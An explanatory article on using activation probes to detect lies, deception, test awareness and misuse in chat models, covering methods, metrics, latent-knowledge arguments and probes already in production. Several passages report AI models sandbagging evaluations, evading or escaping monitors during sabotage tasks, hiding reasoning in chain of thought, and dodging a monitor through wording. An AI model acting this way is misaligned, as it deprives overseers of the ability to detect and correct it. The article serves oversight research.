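# Probing chat models for truthfulness and intent

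## What does a probe read in a conversation?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the numbers inside a neural network. On a chat model (a language model trained further to act as an assistant in dialogue), a probe might estimate whether a reply is a lie, whether the model is treating the conversation as a test, or whether a user's request is dangerous. Interest in probes comes from the worry that training may teach a model to write what pleases people, whether or not it is true. The numbers inside the model may carry information that its text leaves out.

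Probing is older than chat models. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio fitted linear classifiers to image-recognition networks in 2016, and over the next few years researchers used probes mostly to find out what language models had learned about grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. Work on truth and falsehood followed, and probes are now used in deployed systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are appealing partly because they require little extra computation. The model already has to compute its internal numbers to answer, so the only addition is the probe itself.

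### From text to activations

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace a token's list but adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the step at layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, a list of numbers for each token called the residual stream. The list's value at a given layer is an activation, and most probes take activations as input. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

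Attention in chat models runs only backwards, so the activation at a token can depend on everything earlier in the conversation but on nothing later. This matters a good deal when a researcher decides where to place a probe.

A chat model processes a dialogue as one long string of tokens. A fixed format, the chat template, inserts special markers that divide the string into a system turn (instructions from whoever runs the service), user turns and assistant turns. These markers are also tokens and have their own activations. In one dataset that Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the template tokens made up 53% of a training example and were identical in both classes. The researchers left these tokens out because they diluted the signal.

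The assistant is the product of two stages of training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which yields a base model that will continue any document in any voice. In post-training, they fine-tune it on example dialogues and often add reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of reply that human raters prefer. For example, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-2-chat, which had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with Mistral-7b-instruct, which had only fine-tuning. Either way, the result is still a next-token predictor. It plays a helpful assistant by default, but a system prompt can get it to play a different character.

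### Building a probe

Probing starts with labelled examples, so researchers must first decide what the label means. An error is a false statement that the model believes. A knowing falsehood, called a "lie" below, is a statement the model makes while believing it false, whatever its purpose. Strategic deception is an attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train their probes only on lies and deliberately leave out deceptive intent and true but misleading statements. Even this narrower label assumes there is some way to establish what a model believes, which philosophers dispute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a working test of belief for their prompted lies. They ask the model each question without any pressure and keep only the questions it answers correctly.

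The best training examples differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio wrote two versions of a conversation for each of 306 true facts, one with a system prompt describing the assistant as honest and one describing it as deceptive. The user requests a fact, and the assistant's answer breaks off five words before its end, so that a sentence about Pluto stops at "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The assistant's words up to that point are the same in both versions. The probe reads only this fragment, 7 tokens out of 56, because the system prompt contains the label, and a classifier with access to it would merely learn to spot the word "deceptive". Attention still carries information from the system prompt into the fragment, so the probe may be detecting a readiness to deceive or little more than a trace of the instruction.

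The negative examples need as much care as the positive ones. In 29% of Bajwa and Poesio's negative examples for sycophancy (deference to a user's false belief), the user was right and the assistant honestly agreed. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would wrongly flag these as sycophancy.

Researchers also have to choose which layer and token to probe. They commonly fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. Von Rütte and colleagues found that probes at late layers of Llama-2-chat could classify whether a reply was appropriate to the request with about 90% accuracy. The choice of token, discussed in the next part, depends on the question.

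The simplest probe is the difference of means. Suppose each of a model's activations has just two numbers, and that they average (0.9, 0.1) over many honest replies and (0.1, 1.0) over many lies. Subtracting the honest mean from the lying mean gives the direction (−0.8, 0.9). The probe scores an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The honest mean scores −0.63 and the lying mean 0.82, and the threshold is halfway between them, at 0.095. A new reply with the activation (0.3, 0.7) scores 0.3 × (−0.8) + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.39, which is above the threshold, so the probe classes it as a lie.

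Logistic regression, the main alternative, also uses one weighted sum. It computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b repeatedly until these outputs match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Unlike the difference of means, which depends only on each group's average, logistic regression also accounts for the spread within the groups, so it can give less weight to a number that differs between them on average but is very noisy. It is often the better detector for that reason, though it can more easily fit quirks of the training set.

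A midpoint threshold is fine for an illustration, but in practice researchers often choose the threshold based on the rate of false alarms they can tolerate. Cooney and colleagues run their probes on ordinary chat replies and set the threshold so that 1% of those replies would be flagged.

Finally, researchers have to test the probe on examples they did not use to build it. Von Rütte and colleagues hold back a quarter of their 512 examples for each concept, and Bajwa and Poesio hold back a fifth of their facts. This guards against memorisation, but the held-back examples are written in the same way as the rest, so a probe can pass by using an accidental feature of the wording. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on separate datasets with other kinds of scenario. Kramár and colleagues go further by tuning thresholds on one kind of data and testing on others, including much longer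 conversations and attempts to trick the model. They found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones.

### Where to read

A probe on the last token before the reply, usually the closing marker of the chat template, reads the model's state after it has processed the whole conversation but before it has written any of the answer. The probe can show how the model has represented the situation or the user, and perhaps what kind of reply is coming. It cannot show that a statement is a lie, since the model has not yet made the statement. The relevant information is also not guaranteed to collect at this token. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses this position to separate prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like real use, with directions built from only 16 pairs. In five of the six models, the probe did best from the middle layers onwards.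 In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers and was close to chance after that, so the paper also reports an average over all the prompt's tokens.

A probe can read activations over the reply, while the model is making the statement. Cooney and colleagues reproduce a method from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the probe scores every token the assistant writes outside its reasoning and averages the scores. Some properties appear in only one part of a reply. Whether the model complies tends to show in the opening words ("Sorry, I cannot"), and von Rütte and colleagues read only the first 16 tokens. Activations over a reply also encode its wording, so if the lies in a test set are worded differently from the honest answers, a probe can do well on the text alone. One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets avoids this by using exactly the same question and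 answer in the honest and deceptive cases, so that only the situation in the system prompt makes the answer deceptive.

The third option is to add a follow-up question once the reply is finished. Cooney and colleagues ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at its yes or no. Hollinsworth and colleagues write in the answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and take the difference between the two scores, which cancels whatever the conversation contributes equally to both. A follow-up concentrates the relevant information at a known position and makes the model process whether it was honest, which it might not have done while writing. But the question helps create the state it measures, so the reading is evidence of how the model represents its reply when asked, and only indirect evidence of what happened while it wrote the reply. Hollinsworth and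 colleagues also found that detection varied widely with the follow-up's phrasing on their smallest model, and far less on larger ones.

Wherever a probe reads, its many readings must be combined into one. Averaging them fails on long texts because a few high scores barely change the average. If 20 tokens out of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and averages the scores accordingly, but Kramár and colleagues found that it also made errors on long inputs. Their MultiMax probe keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. Another of their designs averages scores over ten-token windows and keeps the highest average, so it depends less on a single stray token.

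A probe can also read several layers at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues take activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, at every token of the final user and assistant turns. Their largest design, the axial probe, is a small transformer (the type of network that chat models are built on) that attends first across tokens and then across layers, so it can detect patterns that no single activation contains. It is also powerful enough to compute some things from the activations on its own, so its success does not by itself show that the chat model had already computed them.

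### Measuring a detector

Papers in this area often report three figures, which can give quite different impressions of the same probe. Suppose the two-number probe above scores three lies at 0.70, 0.39 and 0.05, and three honest replies at 0.20, −0.10 and −0.50.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest reply; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because it doesn't require a threshold, and thresholds do not transfer between kinds of probe or between datasets.

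Balanced accuracy does need a threshold. It is the average of the share of lies the probe flags and the share of honest replies it passes, so it does not depend on how many of each the test set contains. At a threshold of 0.095, the probe flags two of the three lies and passes two of the three honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.25 removes the one false alarm and increases balanced accuracy to 0.83, with no change to the probe.

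Recall at a fixed false-positive rate comes closest to what an operator wants to know. It is the share of lies a probe catches when it is allowed to flag, say, 1% of honest replies. Even a 1% rate produces many false alarms if lies are rare. With one lie in every thousand replies and a recall of 90%, the probe raises about eleven false alarms for each lie it catches. Recall is also sensitive to how the threshold is set. Cooney and colleagues found a fault in the published threshold code for Apollo's probe, and correcting it lowered recall from at least 96% to 73.2%.

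### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A high score on any of these measures shows that a probe can recover a property from the activations, but we may still learn little about the model from it. The probe may be computing the property itself, or the information may be present without affecting anything the model does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the first possibility in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech and added a meaningless control task. For the control, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept in all contexts. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe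 could learn almost any labelling, its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the use of selectivity to judge probes. It describes a probe that scored as the least selective, although the paper's other tests gave the opposite result. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels. The objection has some force, because an activation that clearly identifies its word makes that word's random label easier to look up, so the control partly measures the model.

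Researchers still use the idea, adapting it to the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For a lie probe, the shortcuts might be reply length or the presence of a role-play instruction.

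Control tasks do not address the second possibility. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The results of von Rütte and colleagues suggest a milder version of this. Mistral-7b-instruct complied with 89.1% of their test prompts, including harmful ones, while Llama-2-chat complied with 48.4%. Yet a probe could tell appropriate from inappropriate replies almost as well in Mistral (about 85% accuracy) as in Llama (about 90%), so the distinction apparently had much less influence on Mistral's behaviour.

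Researchers have to interfere with a piece of information to find out whether a model uses it. They can remove it by subtracting from each activation its component along the probe's direction. In the two-number example, this turns (0.3, 0.7) into roughly (0.52, 0.46), which scores exactly zero. If the model's behaviour then changes, the information probably mattered, provided the subtraction did not damage something else. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

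Researchers can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it writes. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that adding one unit moves the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one; in the example, (0.9, 0.1) plus (−0.8, 0.9) gives (0.1, 1.0). In the best-known success, described by Barez and colleagues, adding or removing a direction strongly changes how often a model refuses prompts. That direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers.

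A probe that detects a behaviour well does not always steer it well. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave the best detection and the difference of means gave the best steering for deception and high-stakes situations, while the reverse held for sycophancy. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection. This is acceptable for an operator who only wants an alarm, because a reliable correlate of lying is enough to prompt a closer look. But a claim about a model's aims is a claim about what drives its behaviour, so it needs evidence beyond a detection score.

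## How would reading activations help to align a chat model?

Post-training rewards a chat model for replies that people approve of. When raters can check an answer, they mostly approve of true ones. When they can't, a plausible falsehood gets the same reward as a correct answer, and a falsehood they already believe gets a higher one. Asking the model whether its answer is true, or whether it has undisclosed aims, only produces another reply shaped by the same training. The argument for probes is that a capable model may need to represent the truth accurately in its activations even when it writes something false, and raters did not score those activations.

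### The problem of latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this argument using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted video, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good to them. Some of these actions could let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good as if the diamond were safe. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, so the system contains information that people need but can't get from the video.

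The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened and hope its answers stay honest on cases they cannot follow. But two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents, such as which position in space holds the diamond, and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that. The two agree on cases people understand. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces them.

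A probe is a very simple reporter and has the same problem. A probe trained on statements that people can check might pick up either the model's representation of what is true or its representation of what people believe. The two match throughout the training set but diverge on questions that people can't check, which is where a probe would be useful.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tried this on real language models that were fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually still gave the correct answer. This is encouraging, but the errors came from an artificial trigger and were unrelated to human approval.

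Christiano and colleagues kept to facts about the outside world and deliberately avoided asking what an AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. Later proposals for chat models address those questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider detectors for strategic deception, which would have to detect a model's aim as well as its beliefs. They leave out faults such as flattery, because developers can measure flattery in a model's behaviour and train it away. Internal evidence matters most when a model behaves well because it recognises a test, since the tester can then learn very little from its good behaviour.

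### Where the argument could fail

The argument for reading activations applies only when a chat model's replies are poor evidence of what it believes or intends, and often they aren't. On questions that raters can check easily, the model's plain answer may be as good as any probe and take less work to obtain.

Probing also requires the model to hold something in its activations that differs from what it writes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications by writing summaries for a second copy of itself to judge. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model ended up describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, but it may equally have picked up a habit of harsher wording without representing the monitor at all, in which case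 there is no plan for a probe to find. A model can also come to believe the falsehood. Smith and colleagues show that some prompts appear to change a model's beliefs, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere may be sincere.

Even if the model represents the truth and its own plan, a probe trained on cases that people could label still has to find those representations in the cases that matter. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough reliably labeled examples of strategic deception. They also point out that a trained reflex and a calculated deception may have little in common inside the model, so a detector could detect one and miss the other.

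The claim that training did not shape the internal evidence is only roughly true. Raters see text, but training changes the weights that produce the activations, so it changes the activations too. They remain useful evidence because no reward depends on how the model represents the truth. They become less reliable once a developer rewards a model for a low probe score, or repeatedly chooses among versions of a model by that score.

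### Why not read the chain of thought?

Many chat models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A text monitor (a second language model that judges the first from its written output) can read this chain of thought without a probe. OpenAI has relied heavily on this kind of monitoring, though Gizmodo reports that several of the company's researchers co-authored a 2025 paper calling it valuable but "fragile".

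OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

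OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some reasons to read activations. Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and it can control what it writes in them. Testers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate upper-case and lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. When told not to reason about a trivia question, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. In one set of health questions, an inserted cue shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the cue.

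Monitors that read text still catch a great deal. In one evaluation, a monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions, and that OpenAI tuned to miss as little as possible, detected nearly all the sabotage. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which the model was told to hide, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. However, Astra can now do much more without writing any reasoning. A monitor that sees only actions may detect a deleted database, but it can't distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary incompetence.

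Models' reasoning may become harder to follow. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain the change in Astra's control over its reasoning. It lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

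When a model's written reasoning is less informative, researchers have more reason to use probes but a harder time testing them. Cooney and colleagues, for example, read the chain of thought to check that their test models held the beliefs they denied. If the chain of thought stops reflecting what a model believes, researchers lose one of their best sources of labels for testing probes.

### What each use demands of a probe

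Monitoring live conversations is the most obvious use. The probe must run on every exchange using almost no extra compute, raise few false alarms, and work on inputs unlike its training data. The last requirement is hard to meet. A linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 99% of the cyberattack requests in very long ones. People will also look for inputs that evade a deployed probe.

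An auditor examining a model before release has more freedom. Auditors choose the prompts, can repeat a test many times and can follow up a doubtful reading, so a noisy probe may still be useful. But they don't know what fault they are looking for and have no labelled examples of it, so a probe for something general, such as whether the model treats a situation as a test, may be more useful. When Apollo Research examined Astra for OpenAI, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A probe might detect that a model is treating a situation as a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

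Investigators of a single incident often need to know what the model believed. Anthropic recreated an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions during a cybersecurity test. Two newer models also took harmful actions in the recreation, though less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. This was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. An investigator would want to know whether a model that writes such a statement also represents the environment as simulated, or writes it as an excuse. An investigator with the full transcript and the same model can recompute the activations afterward. But the probe used to read them would need to track that specific belief, and to have been validated on real and simulated settings that look alike.

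Steering needs a direction in the model's activations that affects behaviour, and a direction that works well for detection may not do so. An auditor could use steering to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether it then behaves worse, provided the steering does not damage its reasoning in other ways.

Using a probe as a training signal demands the most of it, because the probe must stay accurate even when training rewards the model for evading it. If a developer penalises responses that the probe flags as dishonest, training can lower the penalty by making the model more honest or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the dishonesty.

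### Rare deception and false alarms

The rarer deception is, the more false alarms a live monitor raises for each case it catches. Suppose a model holds one million conversations and deceives the user in 100 of them. A probe with 90% recall catches 90 of these. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest conversations. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

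| | Deceptive conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then an independent second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Probe, then a check that repeats a fifth of its false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

The operator also could not tell from the number of alarms whether any deception had occurred. With no deception, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and that total would typically vary by about 100 by chance. The 100 deceptive conversations add only 89 alarms, which is less than that variation.

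A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the probe's. Running it only on the conversations the probe flagged leaves 81 deceptive conversations and about 100 honest ones, few enough for people to read. However, the two checks together miss 19 deceptions, compared with 10 for the probe alone. The gain is also much smaller if their errors are correlated. If both checks respond to the same innocent feature, such as a role-play instruction, and the second repeats a fifth of the probe's false alarms, about 2,000 honest conversations remain and only 4% of the alarms are correct. A second probe trained on the same examples is therefore a poor choice for the second check, and a text monitor is probably better.

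### A weak hope and a strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several auditing tools. It can be useful even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, because auditors can check its alarms against other evidence. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer could then base part of a safety case on that claim.

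The probe from the example above would not meet that standard. Suppose auditors begin with even odds that the model has the goal and knows it. The model denies having the goal when asked, and the probe does not flag the denial. The probe would leave a lie unflagged 10% of the time and an honest denial unflagged 99% of the time, so the probability that the denial is honest rises from 50% to about 91%. Reaching 95% would take recall of almost 95% at the same false-positive rate. Auditors would also have to establish that these rates hold for this particular model and question, which is much harder.

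There is a reasonable case for settling for the weak hope. Developers ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and even an honest model could have a bad goal that it is unable to report. However, Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous models may need to know their own goal across many conversations to pursue it undetected. A single harmful act could also be a mistake that will not recur, and evidence that the model had a harmful goal as well would be a better reason to expect more harm.

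The strong hope also faces a circular problem. To test a detector, researchers need a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and verifying that is itself a form of lie detection. Their test cases can therefore include only lies that are detectable somewhere, which excludes any model that hides its belief everywhere. The probes lost much of their accuracy on models that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny hidden behaviour. The researchers judge the strong hope well out of reach but the weak one still plausible.

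### What production probes detect

Companies already run probes on live traffic, but the published examples detect dangerous uses of a model. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind train their probes on activations from the user's input, labeled by whether the user asks for help with a cyberattack. The harmless examples include questions that resemble these requests, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

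The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of the harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests and 42.5% of those another model had disguised inside a story. Its overall weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Letting the probe decide clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

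*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic, designed to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, including the reply as the model writes it, and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separately trained language model. The probe and the language model seem to pick up different signals, which makes them useful together as a second check. The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Anthropic also uses a probe, backed by a language-model classifier, to screen Claude Opus 5's traffic for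 cyber misuse.

These probes are trained on labels for whether a request or an exchange is harmful, and the labels don't cover the model's honesty or aims. Google's probe should flag a request for malware whether the model intends to refuse or comply. Neither company trains its probe to react when a model lies about the results of a harmless coding task. The probes can still detect misconduct by a model when it does something that the company also forbids its users to do. Anthropic says that its production safeguards, including classifiers for cyber misuse, would have added a layer of defence that was missing when its models took harmful actions in cybersecurity tests. But a classifier that stopped such an attack would not show whether the model was following its instructions as it understood them or pursuing an aim of its own. OpenAI does monitor Astra specifically for misconduct by the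 model, but it uses the text of the inputs, the chain of thought, and the model's actions and their results.

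## Does a chat model represent what is true apart from what it says?

A lie detector works only if the model's activations track the truth even when its reply is false. The production probes at Google and Anthropic don't depend on this. Researchers have good evidence that language models' activations separate simple true statements from simple false ones. They have found it much harder to show that a given probe detects what the model represents as true, rather than something that merely correlates with truth in the probe's training data. Much of the early work also studied base models reading statements written by someone else, instead of chat models making their own claims.

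### Probes trained on true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts to train and test a truth probe. For most topics, they took a true statement from a table, such as one giving hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and made a false one by substituting the value from another row. The probe was a small neural network that read the model's activation at the end of each statement. They tested it on each topic after training it only on the other five, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the tested topic. At the best of five layers, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b, a base model from Facebook, and 83% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%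 accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

Accuracy on LLaMA 2 ranged from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained more about cities, which would make sense, since a truth probe can't extract knowledge the model lacks. The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT had generated. It rated about 70% of them as true, perhaps because it counted anything plausible as true, and its accuracy was at most 64%. A stricter threshold, chosen on a separate part of the data, raised that to 71%.

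Despite its title, the paper's explanation of why models write falsehoods doesn't involve lying. A model can't take back a token, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true continuations remain. GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is wrong. A model could therefore represent the finished sentence as false without having intended to write a falsehood.

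The classifier also failed to generalise to statements containing the word "not", a result from Levinstein and Herrmann that Marks and Tegmark (2023) recount in *The Geometry of Truth*. It may have learned to detect close association between names instead of truth. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same two closely associated names, but only the first is true. A classifier that detects association will therefore do well on affirmative statements and get negated ones backwards. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) gives the more general explanation that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with a second direction that reverses under negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

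Marks and Tegmark built their own datasets to expose shortcuts of this kind. They used simple, unambiguous statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, and paired them with their opposites. They also wanted to rule out that probes detect likely text, since true sentences are often more likely than false ones. Negated statements can be likely but false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country. For negated translations, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was −0.89.

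The probes generalized much better than the earlier failures would suggest. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2, probes trained only on statements comparing two numbers scored above 95% on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements were improbable. Scale seemed to matter, since true and false "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion model but along a common direction in the 70-billion model.

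Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it a prompt that labels statements as TRUE or FALSE, added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, and measured how far the model moved towards treating it as true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction trained on statements about cities and their negations moved it 85% of the way, and a logistic regression direction moved it 33%, although the two detected truth about equally well. These results are causal evidence that the model uses the directions, but a difference-of-means direction trained on likely and unlikely text, which detected truth poorly, still moved the model 70% of the way. This may be because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the vocabulary statements used for this test, though the researchers list the result among those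 they could not explain.

Their statements were all uncontroversial, so the probes could equally be detecting what people commonly believe. Christiano and colleagues raised this difficulty with their human simulator, and better datasets of familiar facts don't remove it. It is also unclear how well truth probes work when the form of a statement changes in ordinary ways. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests several kinds of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, on original and transformed versions of statements, and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

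### Searching for truth without labels

A supervised probe is never trained on truths that a model represents but people don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and on the hope that few other features in a model's activations follow the same pattern.

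CCS starts from yes-no questions and turns each into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both. The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p(x+) for the "Yes" version and p(x−) for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

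[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, this term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The second term keeps a probe from reaching zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every text, because each pair then has a loss of 0.25.

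To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives 0.85 for the first pair. However, the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of zero, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate, though they describe a way to choose between the two in principle, using statements joined by "and".

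CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Probes also transferred between unrelated tasks. One trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets.

The test closest to lying put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. These had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The models behaved similarly when the opening questions were answered correctly, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the result isn't clear evidence that UnifiedQA still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. CCS also stayed accurate only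 on activations from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. On activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. None of the experiments involved a model that was deceiving anyone.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe could output (1, 0) when the question has the property and (0, 1) when it doesn't. Both outputs have a loss of zero, so this probe has the same CCS loss as a perfect truth probe.

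Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing p with 1 − p on the questions where two sortings differ turns any probe that produces one sorting into a probe that produces the other, without changing the loss. This requires a small correction to the loss, because the original formula gives (0.9, 0.2) a loss of 0.05 but its flipped version, (0.1, 0.8), a loss of 0.02, a difference that nothing about truth justifies.

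The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked about the sentiment of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the CCS probes' accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%, and many of them instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

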